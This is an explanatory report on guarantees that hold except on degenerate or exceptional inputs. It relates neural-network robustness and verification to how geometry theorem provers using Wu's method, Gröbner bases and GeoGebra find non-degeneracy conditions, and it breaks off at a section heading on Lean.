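# AI guarantees that hold almost everywhere and the inputs where they fail

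## What a guarantee with exceptions says

Many statements in mathematics are true except in special cases. For example, three points in the plane determine exactly one circle unless they lie on a single line. Statements that engineers prove about artificial intelligence (AI) systems also have exceptions. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of several classes. Its answer on a photograph is stable if no very small change to the photograph alters it. Answers may be stable for many inputs, but not for those close to the border between two classes. People often ignore such exceptions because their share of all possible cases is small or zero. For an AI system, whether that is safe depends on how one measures that share and on where the inputs come from.

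The circle shows how an exception arises. Put two of the points at (0, 0) and (1, 0) and the third at (x, y). The centre of any circle through the first two lies on the vertical line halfway between them, at some height k. The centre must be as far from (0, 0) as from (x, y), which gives

k = (x² + y² − x) / 2y.

If y is not zero, there is one value of k and therefore one circle. If y is zero, the three points lie on a line and the formula divides by zero. No circle passes through three different points on a line. If the third point coincides with one of the others, infinitely many circles pass through them. Geometers call such positions degenerate cases. They fit the words "three points" but not the figure the theorem was meant to describe. Kovács, Recio and Vélez (2018), in *Detecting truth, just on parts*, observe that once a theorem's hypotheses are translated into equations, even a well-established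 theorem rarely holds in every case that satisfies them, because the equations usually don't exclude cases such as a triangle collapsed to a line.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) give the standard definition of a stable answer from a classifier in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. A classifier F is ε-locally robust at an input x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. They note that no nontrivial classifier has this property everywhere, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to a border between classes. Suppose the inputs form a square with side 1, and the classifier puts the left half in one class and the right half in another. With ε = 0.01, local robustness fails in a strip 0.02 wide down the middle.

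### The general form

Both statements have the same form:

for every x in D outside E, property P holds.

D is the domain, the set of cases the statement is about. For the circle, D contains all triples of points, E contains the triples that lie on a line, and P is the property that exactly one circle passes through the triple. For the classifier, D is the square, E is the strip, and P is local robustness. In some guarantees, x stands for the adjustable numbers inside an AI system rather than an input, but the form is the same.

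A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do on which inputs. A guarantee is a specification together with a proof or statistical bound showing that the system meets it. The exception set E contains the inputs in D for which the property is false or unproved, so it can include inputs for which the property is true but unproved. A guarantee can also be true but useless because E is too large. If E is all of D, the guarantee covers no inputs.

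The comparison between geometry and AI is this report's own, except where a source is named. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) makes part of it. For classifiers built from polynomials, the border between classes is an algebraic variety, the set of solutions to some polynomial equations. The triples of points that lie on a line also form an algebraic variety.

### Measure zero and probability one

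A measure is a rule that gives each set a size. The usual measure is length on a line, area in the plane, volume in space, and n-dimensional volume for inputs made up of n numbers. A set has measure zero if boxes of arbitrarily small total size can cover it. For example, the diagonal of a square with side 1 has measure zero in the plane because k smaller squares with side 1/k can cover it, and their total area, 1/k, shrinks towards zero as k grows. A property holds almost everywhere if the set of cases where it fails has measure zero.

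"With probability one" is the same idea for a probability distribution, which is a measure with total size 1. A point chosen uniformly at random from the square misses the diagonal with probability one. It could still be on the diagonal, because outcomes with probability zero can happen: each point of the square has probability zero, and one of them is chosen.

Collinear triples of points have measure zero among all triples. In the classifier example, the border is a line, so it has measure zero too, but the strip where local robustness fails has an area of 0.02. This difference recurs with AI guarantees. The weak property that x has some neighborhood, however small, with a single class fails only on the border. The useful property, which requires a single class within a distance ε chosen in advance, fails on a set of positive measure.

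Whether exceptions are negligible depends on the measure. Computers commonly store a colour as three numbers between 0 and 1, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Every colour has a hue, such as orange or violet, except the greys, where the three numbers are equal. The colours fill a cube, and the greys form a line through it from the black corner to the white one. A line has no volume, so a colour picked uniformly at random from the cube has a hue with probability one. If the colours come from a black-and-white scanner instead, every pixel is grey, so the same exceptions occur with probability one.

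To put this generally, write λ(E) for the volume of the exception set and μ(E) for the probability that an input in actual use falls in it. Zero volume implies zero probability only if μ gives probability zero to every set without volume, a condition that mathematicians call absolute continuity. The scanner's distribution violates it. When the volume is tiny but positive, absolute continuity is not enough. If the inputs are nowhere more than c times as dense as an even spread would be, then

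μ(E) ≤ c · λ(E),

and everything depends on c. Suppose that the inputs in use spread evenly over a smaller cube, with half the side of the full one. In n dimensions the smaller cube has 1/2ⁿ of the full volume, so c is 2ⁿ. For an image of 784 pixels this is about 10²³⁶, and a small volume then gives no useful limit on the probability.

### Neural networks and verifiers

Most of the AI guarantees discussed below concern neural networks. A neural network is a function made of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to each result. That simple function is typically ReLU in work on verification. ReLU(x) = max(0, x), so it leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neural network that classifies has one output for each class, and its answer is the class with the largest output. The border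 between two classes consists of the inputs where their outputs tie for largest.

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use a very small network as an example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and its output is

max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂).

This equals 2x₁ where x₁ is larger than x₂, and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere. Its graph is two flat pieces that meet in a fold above the diagonal x₁ = x₂. Only on the fold does the function lack a gradient, which gives its rate of change in each direction, so the network has a gradient almost everywhere. Athavale and colleagues show how the network computes by working through the input (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the fold. People who choose inputs by hand tend to pick round numbers, so their inputs are more likely to land on the fold than inputs drawn evenly from the square.

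A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes it as an algorithm that returns "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it returns "true" only if the network meets the specification, and complete if it returns "true" whenever the network does.

Most verifiers work by computing bounds. In the small network, the input to the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2, so that ReLU changes nothing. The input to the second lies between −1 and 1, a range that includes the bend in ReLU at 0. Athavale and colleagues enclose the bent graph in a straight-sided shape, which is easier to carry through the later layers but contains some points that the network never reaches. They conclude that the output lies between 0 and 3, although it never exceeds 2. A verifier with only this bound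 could not prove "the output is at most 2", and would have to return "unknown" for a true statement. Cutting the square along the diagonal fixes this. On each half the second ReLU is a straight-line function, so the bound is exact and the verifier can prove the statement. Cutting up the domain in this way is called branch and bound. The example also shows that an exception set can depend on how much effort went into the proof, since the cut shrinks the unproved region from the whole square to nothing.

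Verifiers now handle fairly large networks, though usually on small domains. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools. Each task consisted of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks on the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample, an input that violates the property, in 1,182. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but the task covered only changes to the pixels of one particular photograph. Most of the other benchmarks likewise cover only the surroundings of chosen examples or a part of the input space. The software was also not always as sound as the theory behind it. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that was wrong or lacked the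 required counterexample. The winner had one such result, and the last-placed tool, an unfinished program with a late bug, had 955.

### What happens on the exceptions

A guarantee does not specify what the system does on E. The system may be wrong there. For example, the classifier may give an answer that an invisible change to the photograph would reverse, or the network's output may break a safety limit.

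The system may also abstain, meaning that it gives no answer or does not certify the one it gives. Leino and colleagues build networks with an extra output for abstaining, which the network selects when an input might be too close to the border. Abstaining can still be a nuisance, since the withheld answer may have been correct and stable, but the user at least knows that the system abstained.

The property can also be meaningless on E. For example, grey has no hue, and if two of three points coincide, no single circle passes through them, so "the centre of the circle" is undefined. *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2009) discusses this problem in Euclid's proofs. Euclid assumed that points are distinct and that the corners of a triangle do not lie on one line. Avigad and colleagues quote Wu Wen-tsün, who developed an algebraic method for proving geometric theorems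 by computer, and who wrote that in degenerate cases a theorem is "meaningless or false". Wu complained that such cases can turn up unnoticed in the middle of a proof. Avigad and colleagues think this overstates the problem for Euclid, whose proofs mostly avoid degenerate cases if the construction starts from a sufficiently general position. They add that Euclid's conclusions sometimes still hold in degenerate cases, though one may first have to decide how to read them.

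Cases where a guarantee is meaningless need a different repair from cases where it is false. A false case needs a better system or a narrower claim, while a meaningless one needs a decision about what the program should return. Programs generally return something even when there is no right answer. For example, common software for converting colours gives grey, which has no hue, a hue of 0, which is also the number for red. A later program that sorts pictures by hue will then wrongly file the greys with the reds.

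An author can also shrink D until it no longer contains the exceptions. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) covers only inputs for which the leading class's score exceeds every other score by a set amount, since inputs near a decision boundary cannot satisfy the property. This makes the statement provable, but the classifier will still answer as before on the excluded inputs unless someone adds a check on the scores.

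### The argument for ignoring exceptions

Kovács and colleagues call the degenerate parts of a geometric problem "in some sense, negligible". A geometer who wants to know whether a theorem is basically right may need nothing more. Someone who wants to rely on an AI system needs a longer argument, with five premises:

1. The exceptions have zero or tiny measure. This is false if the property fails, or remains unproved, on a sizeable region of the domain.
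2. The machine computes in the space to which that measure applies. This is false if the proof concerns exact real numbers and the machine rounds them.
3. Inputs near an exception are harmless. This is false if errors grow, or the property already fails in practice, at some distance from the exception itself.
4. Inputs in use are spread out with respect to that measure. This is false if they gather on a thin set, as the scanner's pixels gather on the line of greys.
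5. Nobody chooses inputs because they are exceptions. This is false if an attacker, or an automatic search that scores inputs by how badly the system does, goes looking for them.

Therefore people can use the guarantee as if it had no exceptions.

If a premise is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. The phrase "zero or tiny" in the first premise also combines two claims of different strength. If the chance of hitting an exception is exactly zero, the expected number of failures is zero however often people use the system. But at a one-in-a-million chance per use, a billion uses will hit about a thousand exceptions, so the severity of each failure matters a great deal.

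Probabilities of this kind are exactly zero only when the inputs are real numbers. A typical image file allows 256 levels each of red, green and blue, which gives 16,777,216 colours, of which 256 are grey. A colour picked uniformly at random therefore has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being grey, and a million such pixels would include about fifteen greys. Szász and colleagues accordingly distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed network, the function a particular machine computes, and show that a proof about the first need not hold for the second. The competition organisers met the same difficulty when they checked counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical details of the computation can determine whether a counterexample extremely close to the boundary of a property is valid, and that using a fixed software version makes the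 verdict repeatable but still dependent on the software.

Measuring E can support the other four premises, but not the fifth. An attacker needs only one exception, so the size of E matters only to the extent that it makes one harder to find. Searching for exceptions is routine. Several tools in the 2026 competition begin each task by looking for an input that violates the property, and attempt a proof only if they fail to find one.

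How much the premises matter also depends on what the system does on its exceptions. If it reliably abstains on E and on everything close to E, an attacker who finds an exception gets a refusal instead of a wrong answer, and a user whose inputs often fall there gets many refusals. The last two premises then matter much more for the system's usefulness than for the safety of its answers.

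## How geometry provers find and state degenerate cases

Computer programs have proved geometry theorems since the 1950s. *Formalization and Implementation of Algebraic Methods in Geometry* (Marić, Petrović and colleagues, 2012) credits the biggest successes to programs that translate a figure into polynomial equations and then work only with the equations. Along with a proof, such a program lists the non-degeneracy conditions under which the proof is valid, for example "A and B are different points". The figures that violate a condition make up the exception set E, so the list gives the user E in exact form. However, the conditions may exclude figures for which the theorem is true, and they depend on choices the user made before the proof began.

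### From a figure to equations

The diagonals of a parallelogram cut each other in half. To prove this by algebra, Elias (2006), in *Automated Geometric Theorem Proving*, puts one corner A at (0, 0), a second corner B at (u₁, 0) and a third corner C at (u₂, u₃). The three numbers u₁, u₂ and u₃ are free variables, which anyone drawing the figure may choose at will. The fourth corner D = (x₁, x₂) and the crossing point O = (x₃, x₄) have dependent variables as coordinates, because the rest of the figure should determine them. There are four hypotheses:

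h₁ = x₂ − u₃ = 0 (CD is parallel to AB)

h₂ = (x₁ − u₁)u₃ − x₂u₂ = 0 (BD is parallel to AC)

h₃ = x₁x₄ − x₃u₃ = 0 (O lies on the diagonal AD)

h₄ = x₄(u₂ − u₁) − (x₃ − u₁)u₃ = 0 (O lies on the diagonal BC)

The conclusion for the diagonal AD is that O is as far from A as from D:

f = x₁² − 2x₁x₃ − 2x₂x₄ + x₂² = 0.

A similar equation covers BC. We can put A at the origin and B on the horizontal axis without losing generality, because sliding and rotating a figure doesn't change its lengths or angles.

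Other theorems take the same form, with hypotheses h₁ = 0, ..., hᵣ = 0 and a conclusion f = 0. The theorem is then that every solution of the hypotheses also solves the conclusion. This differs slightly from the theorem in words, because the equations can also hold in degenerate cases that the wording doesn't cover. Marić and colleagues point out, for example, that the usual equation for "AB is parallel to CD" also holds if A and B are the same point, when there is no line AB.

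### Wu's method

Wu Wen-tsün discovered his method for proving such theorems in 1977. It begins by rearranging the hypotheses into triangular form, in which each equation introduces one new dependent variable. For the parallelogram, one such form is

p₁ = x₂ − u₃

p₂ = u₃x₁ − u₃(u₁ + u₂)

p₃ = 2u₁u₃x₄ − u₁u₃²

p₄ = u₃x₃ − x₁x₄.

These polynomials are combinations of the hypotheses: p₁ is h₁, p₂ is h₂ + u₂h₁, p₃ is u₃(h₃ − h₄) − x₄p₂, and p₄ is −h₃. They are therefore all zero whenever the hypotheses hold. Solving them in order gives x₂ = u₃, then x₁ = u₁ + u₂, then x₄ = u₃/2, then x₃ = (u₁ + u₂)/2. But this requires dividing by u₃ and by 2u₁u₃, so it works only when neither is zero.

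Wu's method avoids fractions by pseudo-division. To remove a variable from f, the program first multiplies f by whatever it would otherwise have had to divide by. Removing x₃ takes a multiplication by u₃, after which p₄ = 0 allows the program to replace u₃x₃ with x₁x₄. What remains is

u₃(x₁² + x₂²) − 2x₄(x₁² + u₃x₂).

To remove x₄, the program multiplies by 2u₁u₃ and uses p₃ = 0 to replace 2u₁u₃x₄ with u₁u₃². This leaves

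2u₁u₃²x₂(x₂ − u₃).

The variable x₁ has dropped out by itself. The last bracket is p₁, so the final remainder is zero. Collecting the steps gives an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

2u₁u₃² · f = 2u₁u₃²x₂ · p₁ − 2(x₁² + u₃x₂) · p₃ − 4u₁u₃x₁ · p₄.

If the hypotheses hold, the right side is zero, so the left side is zero too. One of its factors must then be zero, so f = 0 unless u₁ = 0 or u₃ = 0. The same calculation for the diagonal BC ends in remainder zero under the same two conditions. The program has thus proved the theorem for u₁ ≠ 0 and u₃ ≠ 0, meaning that A and B are different points and C is not on the line through them. Nobody had to think of these conditions beforehand, because they only require the divisors in the calculation to be nonzero.

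In general, write dⱼ for the coefficient of the new variable (in its highest power) in pⱼ. Pseudo-division then gives

d₁^s₁ · ... · dᵣ^sᵣ · f = A₁p₁ + ... + Aᵣpᵣ + R,

where the exponents sⱼ are whole numbers, the Aⱼ are polynomials and R is the remainder. If R is zero, the theorem holds wherever none of the dⱼ is zero. A remainder other than zero refutes the general theorem only if the triangular system does not factor. If it factors, the program has to treat each factor as a separate case, which Elias describes as very rare.

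Wang, in *On Wu's Method for Proving Constructive Geometric Theorems*, adds a step he calls indispensable, in which the program checks whether the hypotheses themselves force some dⱼ to be zero. If they do, no figure satisfies both the hypotheses and the conditions dⱼ ≠ 0, so the proof doesn't apply to any figure. Wang also describes a larger example than the parallelogram, a theorem about the intersections of certain lines that he believed to be new. It had 30 hypotheses in 36 variables. Its proof took about 14 hours on an IBM computer of the time, and one intermediate polynomial had 10,980 terms.

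### The flattened parallelogram

Suppose u₃ = 0, so that A, B and C lie on the horizontal axis. Then h₁ gives x₂ = 0, and h₂ becomes 0 = 0, so it no longer determines x₁, and the fourth corner can be anywhere on the axis. If x₄ is also zero, h₃ and h₄ become 0 = 0 as well, and O can be anywhere on the axis because both diagonals lie along it. For example, let the corners A, B, C and D be at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the axis, and let O be at 0. All four hypotheses hold, but f = 9.

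Rewording the theorem as "the diagonals have the same midpoint" would keep it true for these corners, since the segment from 0 to 3 and the segment from 1 to 2 both have midpoint 1.5. The phrase "the point where the diagonals cross" no longer makes sense here.

Elias splits the solutions of the four hypotheses into four irreducible components. An irreducible component is a set defined by polynomial equations that does not break up into smaller sets of that kind, and its dimension is the number of quantities one can vary independently within it.

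| Equations | Figure | Dimension | Is f always 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = u₁ + u₂, x₂ = u₃, x₃ = (u₁ + u₂)/2, x₄ = u₃/2 | The intended parallelograms | 3 | Yes |
| u₃ = x₂ = x₄ = 0 | All five points on one line | 4 | No |
| u₁ = 0, x₁ = u₂, x₂ = u₃, x₃u₃ = x₄u₂ | B coincides with A, and D with C | 3 | No |
| u₃ = x₁ = x₂ = 0, u₁ = u₂ | D coincides with A, and C with B | 3 | Yes |

A degenerate case need not be a counterexample. The last row is degenerate, but the theorem, as translated, is true there because each diagonal has shrunk to a point, and O is equally far from both ends wherever O lies.

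Whether degenerate cases are negligible depends on the measure. The choices of (u₁, u₂, u₃) with u₃ = 0 form a plane in three-dimensional space, and a plane has no volume. But among all solutions of the hypotheses, the flat figures have dimension 4 and the intended parallelograms only 3. The parallelograms that the theorem is about would therefore have measure zero under four-dimensional volume, and the flat figures would not. Geometers call the flat figures negligible because they measure by the free variables, assuming that someone chooses those first and the rest of the figure follows.

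### Gröbner bases

A different method looks directly for counterexamples, meaning solutions of the hypotheses at which f is not zero. "Not zero" is not an equation, but a device known as Rabinowitsch's trick turns it into one. It adds a new variable t and the equation

f · t − 1 = 0.

If f is not zero, t = 1/f solves the equation f · t − 1 = 0. If f is zero, the equation reads −1 = 0 and has no solution. The theorem therefore has no exceptions if the equations h₁ = 0, ..., hᵣ = 0 and f · t − 1 = 0 have no common solution. To check this, the program computes a Gröbner basis, a standardised list of polynomials with the same common solutions as the original ones. The list consists of only the polynomial 1 exactly when the equations have no common solution in the complex numbers.

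Elias applies this test to the parallelogram and does not get 1, because flattened parallelograms are counterexamples. He says a conclusion "follows strictly" if f is zero at every solution, and *Computer-assisted proofs of "Kariya's theorem" with computer algebra* (2023) describes the resulting test as too strict for the same reason. To locate the counterexamples, the program eliminates t and the dependent variables to get equations in the free variables alone that every counterexample satisfies. The identity from Wu's method gives one such equation. At a counterexample the hypotheses make 2u₁u₃² · f zero, and multiplying by t gives 2u₁u₃² = 0, because f · t is 1. So every counterexample has u₁ = 0 or u₃ = 0, and the two methods give the same conditions. Testing the theorem on randomly chosen figures would be quicker, but it would not reveal the conditions.

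The same trick can exclude a case from the hypotheses. *Automatic Discovery of Geometry Theorems Using Minimal Canonical Comprehensive Gröbner Systems* (Montes and Recio) expresses x ≠ 0 as xy − 1 = 0, where y is an extra variable. Adding u₁u₃ · s − 1 = 0 to the parallelogram's hypotheses removes every figure with u₁ = 0 or u₃ = 0, and the test for counterexamples then gives 1. A related operation, saturation, replaces the hypotheses with all the polynomials that are zero on the solutions left after such a removal. *Dealing with Degeneracies in Automated Theorem Proving in Geometry* (Kovács, Recio and colleagues, 2021) uses saturation to treat all the non-degenerate components together, and proposes examining them one at a time as an alternative.

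Montes and Recio go further: they divide all values of the free variables into cases and describe the solutions in each. Their simplest example is solving ax = b for x. If a ≠ 0, there is one solution. If a = 0 and b ≠ 0, there is none, and if a = b = 0, every x is a solution. The equation for the centre of the circle through three points, 2y · k = x² + y² − x, has the same form, and its three cases are one circle, no circle and infinitely many circles. Listing the cases this way also shows what happens in each exceptional case, which the condition "y ≠ 0" alone does not.

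### Four kinds of truth

So far a component has counted as degenerate if it consists of figures that nobody meant to draw. Provers use a definition that a computer can check. A component is degenerate if the free variables satisfy some polynomial equation throughout it, as u₃ = 0 holds throughout the flat figures. On a non-degenerate component, no such equation holds, so the free variables really are free. With this definition, Kovács and colleagues distinguish the following:

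- A statement is always true if f is zero at every solution of the hypotheses.
- It is generally true, or generically true, if f is zero throughout every non-degenerate component.
- It is generally false, or generically false, if there is no non-degenerate component throughout which f is zero. It may still hold in degenerate cases or for a few special figures.
- It is "true on parts, false on parts" if f is zero throughout some non-degenerate components but not throughout others.

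An always true statement is also generically true. Otherwise the kinds exclude one another. The parallelogram theorem is generically true but not always true.

In Kovács and colleagues' example of a mixed statement, two circles of radius √3, centred at A = (0, 0) and B = (2, 0), cross at (1, √2) and (1, −√2). Let E and F each be one of these crossing points, possibly the same one. The statement is that the line AE is parallel to the line BF. The points are E = (1, e) and F = (1, g), where e and g are each √2 or −√2. The slope of AE is e and the slope of BF is −g, so the lines are parallel if e = −g. The statement is therefore true if E and F are different crossing points and false if they are the same one.

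This example has no free variables, so no component is degenerate and no failure is negligible. Two of the four ways to choose E and F make the lines not parallel and the statement false. These failures arise because "a point where the circles cross" describes both points. Requiring E and F to be different would make the statement true.

A program can sort statements into these kinds by doing two eliminations instead of computing the components, which can be very slow. A statement is generically true if some non-zero polynomial in the free variables alone is zero at every counterexample, because the counterexamples then lie in degenerate components. It is generically false if some non-zero polynomial in the free variables alone is zero at every figure where both the hypotheses and the conclusion hold. If neither polynomial exists, the statement is mixed. The test for falsity works only if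 the set of free variables is as large as possible, and this requirement causes further difficulties.

GeoGebra, an open-source teaching program with millions of users, has run both tests since March 2018. Before then it reported mixed statements as false. In one example, a student marks points A, B and C with AB and AC equally long, then constructs D as a point where the line through C parallel to AB meets the circle around C with radius AB. One of the two possible points completes a rhombus, whose diagonals AD and BC are perpendicular, while the other makes AD and BC parallel. GeoGebra reports that "the diagonals are perpendicular" is true on parts, false on parts, and treats this as a kind of truth with a warning attached. Kovács and colleagues concede that a rigorous mathematics professor would call the statement false, but they prefer GeoGebra's answer because it prompts a student to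 look for the missing hypothesis. For a guarantee that other people will rely on, "false" is the safer answer, because the statement fails on a whole non-degenerate component, not just on a set of measure zero.

### Conditions that people can read

A prover's conditions are polynomials, but a geometer wants statements about points and lines. In *GeoGebra Tools with Proof Capabilities*, Kovács and Sólyom-Gecse (2016) print the log of a run in which GeoGebra had to choose among such conditions. The theorem concerns inversion, a kind of reflection in a circle that moves each point along its ray from the centre until its old distance from the centre times its new one equals the square of the radius. Let the circle have centre A and pass through B, and let a line pass through B and another point C. The theorem is that inversion sends all points D of the line to points on a single circle.

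GeoGebra placed A at (0, 0), eliminated six of the eleven remaining coordinates and interpreted the result as 13 possible sets of conditions. The first set required that C differ from A and that the horizontal coordinate of D not be zero. The second part of this has no geometric meaning, because turning the page would change which positions of D it excludes. Another set contained a long polynomial in five coordinates. GeoGebra chose the thirteenth. With B = (v₃, v₄) and C = (v₅, v₆), it was

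(v₃² + v₄²)² · (v₆v₃ − v₅v₄) ≠ 0.

The first factor is zero only if A and B coincide, and the second only if A, B and C lie on a line. Both conditions make sense for this theorem, because the circle shrinks to a point if A and B coincide, and inversion sends the line to itself rather than to a circle if the line passes through the centre. The whole run took 487 milliseconds.

Any one of the 13 sets would have been enough for a valid proof. A counterexample must therefore violate all 13, so keeping the full list could give a smaller exception set than any single entry does. GeoGebra instead outputs a less precise sentence that a student can understand. To translate an algebraic condition into geometry, the prover that Marić and colleagues built takes the points whose coordinates occur in the condition, tries standard relations such as "these three lie on a line" or "these two lines are perpendicular",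 and checks whether one of them produces the same polynomial. Some conditions match none of these relations and remain in algebraic form.

### Conditions that exclude too much

The conditions are sufficient for the theorem but often not necessary. They guarantee that the calculation never divides by zero, and a different calculation might not involve that division.

The parallelogram already illustrates this. Elias's own program solves for x₃ before x₄, and one of its three conditions is

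2u₁u₃³(u₁ + u₂) ≠ 0.

This excludes every parallelogram with u₁ + u₂ = 0, such as the one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, 1). That figure is a valid parallelogram, and its diagonals bisect each other at (0, ½). But the diagonal from (0, 0) to (0, 1) is vertical, so x₃ = 0 does not determine the height of O. The triangular form used above solves for x₄ first, so it does not require the extra condition.

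Marić and colleagues found that Wu's method attached needless conditions to two classical theorems. The first is that the three altitudes of a triangle, the lines from each corner perpendicular to the opposite side, meet in a point. Wu's method proved this under conditions that included the triangle having no right angle at B, but when there is a right angle at B, the altitudes still meet, at B. The second is Simson's theorem, that if one drops perpendiculars to the three sides of a triangle from a point on the circle through its corners, the feet of the perpendiculars lie on a line. The method gave six conditions, one of which again ruled out a right angle at B. Marić and colleagues constructed the right-angled case separately and proved that Simson's theorem holds there too, under conditions that only keep the triangle from collapsing.

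Right-angled triangles have measure zero among all triangles, so these extra exclusions don't reduce the measure of the cases the theorem covers. The exclusions may still matter a good deal in practice, because people draw and build right angles all the time. In most of the excluded cases that a user would meet, the theorem may be true but unproved.

To find necessary conditions, the program adds the conclusion to the hypotheses, rather than looking at counterexamples, and works out what this implies about the free variables. Montes and Recio apply this to a claim that is generally false. Their example uses the circle of radius 1 around (1, 0), with C = (0, 0) and D = (2, 0) at the ends of a diameter, and any point A. A tangent from A touches the circle at E, and the lines DE and CA cross at F. The claim is that AE and AF are equally long. The calculation shows that this can be true only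 if A lies on the circle or on the vertical line through C. A further check shows that these conditions are also sufficient, provided that A does not lie on the horizontal axis. The circle case is trivial, because A, E and F are then the same point and both lengths are zero.

### Free variables decide what is degenerate

A component is degenerate only relative to a set of free variables, so choosing different free variables can change whether a theorem is generically true. Kovács and colleagues give an example in which the hypothesis is xy = 0, whose solutions form the two axes of the plane, and the conclusion is y = 0, which holds only on the horizontal axis. If x is the free variable, the vertical axis is degenerate, because x = 0 all along it, and the statement is generically true. If y is the free variable, the horizontal axis is degenerate and the statement is generically false. If both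 axes count as non-degenerate, the statement is true on parts and false on parts.

That example is artificial, but the parallelogram behaves the same way. Its hypotheses leave three quantities free on the intended component and four on the flat one. A largest possible set of free variables, such as u₁, u₂, x₁ and x₃, can vary independently only on the flat component. With this choice, the intended parallelograms count as degenerate because they satisfy x₁ = u₁ + u₂. The theorem about the diagonals of a parallelogram is then generically false by the definitions above.

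GeoGebra guards against this by comparing the number of coordinates of the freely placed points with the dimension of the solution set. If the two differ, it advises the user to check the construction for degenerate cases and stops. The equations above would fail this check because they have three free coordinates and a solution set of dimension four. Requiring u₃ ≠ 0 from the start removes the flat figures and reduces the dimension to three. Kovács and colleagues describe the same problem with Euler's formula for the radii of the inner and outer circles of a triangle. With two corners fixed on the horizontal axis and one free, the dimension should be two, but it is three until the user states that the third corner is not on the axis. So a user may have to supply one non-degeneracy condition before the program can compute the rest.

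The same problem arises on a smaller scale for a point on a line, which has one degree of freedom. The program usually makes one coordinate free and computes the other from the line's equation. Marić and colleagues note that if the line is horizontal, the vertical coordinate cannot be the free one. A choice of free variables that works for most positions of a figure can therefore fail for others.

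### Complex numbers and order

Both methods work with complex numbers, which include the square roots of negative numbers, although the points of a real figure have real coordinates. Decision procedures for real numbers exist, but Marić and colleagues describe them as too inefficient for difficult geometry. They say Wu's central insight was that remarkably many geometry theorems remain true with complex coordinates. A theorem that holds for all complex values also holds for the real ones.

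A statement can be true over the real numbers but false over the complex numbers. If a point (x, y) is at distance zero from the origin, then x² + y² = 0. For real numbers, this implies that x and y are both zero, but over the complex numbers x = 1 and y = i is also a solution. A prover that uses complex numbers would therefore reject the true statement that two points at distance zero coincide. For the same reason, the factor v₃² + v₄² in GeoGebra's condition means "A and B are different" only for real coordinates.

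Complex numbers also have no useful order, so the equations cannot express "greater than", "between" or "on the same side of". Wang therefore restricts the method to theorems that involve no order relations. Many theorems depend on order without mentioning it. Elias gives the example of a triangle with an equilateral triangle built on each side. Draw a line from each corner of the original triangle to the new corner opposite it, and the three lines meet in a single point if the new triangles all point outwards. But triangles that fold inwards over the original also satisfy the equations for "equilateral", and for some combinations of outward and inward triangles the lines do not meet. A proof of the theorem as usually worded therefore fails until someone adds a hypothesis about which side each new triangle lies on.

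Kovács and Sólyom-Gecse list further pairs that the algebra cannot separate. The inner and outer bisectors of an angle satisfy the same equation. So do an ellipse and a hyperbola with the same two foci passing through the same point C. The ellipse consists of the points P whose distances to the foci A and B have the same sum as those of C, and the hyperbola of those whose distances have the same difference. Removing the square roots from these definitions leads to the same product of eight factors in both cases, one for each choice of signs in

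AC ± CB = ±AP ± PB.

One factor describes the ellipse, two describe the branches of the hyperbola, and the other five hold only in degenerate cases.

A prover can therefore reject a true theorem. The inner bisectors of a triangle's angles meet in a point, but a prover given the equations will reject this theorem because outer bisectors satisfy them too. If the ambiguity is in the conclusion instead, the prover may accept a weaker statement than the intended one. For example, a proof that a point lies "on the ellipse" actually shows only that it lies on the ellipse or on the hyperbola. A non-degeneracy condition doesn't help in either case, because the unwanted figures are not degenerate. Brown, Kovács and colleagues (2023) have extended a version of GeoGebra to prove some non-trivial statements by real quantifier elimination, which works over the real numbers and can handle inequalities.

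### Euclid's unstated conditions

Wu complained that degenerate cases can turn up unnoticed in the middle of a proof, when it applies an earlier theorem to part of a figure. He objected that checking every such application is cumbersome, and that the traditional approach offers no effective way to determine how far one must restrict a theorem to make it true.

Euclid's Proposition I.16 states that if one extends the side BC of a triangle ABC beyond C to D, the outer angle ACD is greater than either the angle at A or the angle at B. This is false for some flat triangles, because if A lies between B and C, the angle at A and the outer angle are both 180°. To prove the proposition, Euclid marks the midpoint E of AC, extends BE by its own length to F, and applies an earlier theorem about congruent triangles to ABE and CFE. If ABC is not flat, ABE is not flat either, because E lies on the line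 AC and differs from A. The proof therefore needs no separate assumption about ABE, although Wu criticized Euclid for not checking that it is a proper triangle.

This supports the reply by Avigad and colleagues, who know of no proof in the *Elements* that needs a substantial change for this reason. Their mildest objection concerns Proposition I.9, on bisecting an angle, where they think Euclid should have said a few more words. Some of Euclid's conclusions also hold in degenerate cases, which they consider a serious fault only if those cases are interesting.

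The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Wu wanted a procedure that finds the conditions for any theorem, and Euclid's good record does not provide one. But Euclid's unstated conditions are often better than computed ones, since no reader of Euclid would think that a theorem about triangles excludes right-angled ones. Avigad and colleagues keep Euclid's style of proof in their formal system and treat "between" and "on the same side" as basic relations, so order causes no difficulty. However, they require every theorem to state which points must be distinct and which points must not lie on which lines. People who write theorems for proof-checking programs such as Lean must also state these conditions.

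## What happens when a formal statement omits its degenerate cases

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof, but it can't check that the statement is what the writer intended. If the writer forgets a condition that excludes degenerate cases, Lean usually accepts the statement without a warning. The statement then covers those cases too, and a single counterexample among them makes it false, even if the degenerate cases have measure zero.

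### Functions that always return a value

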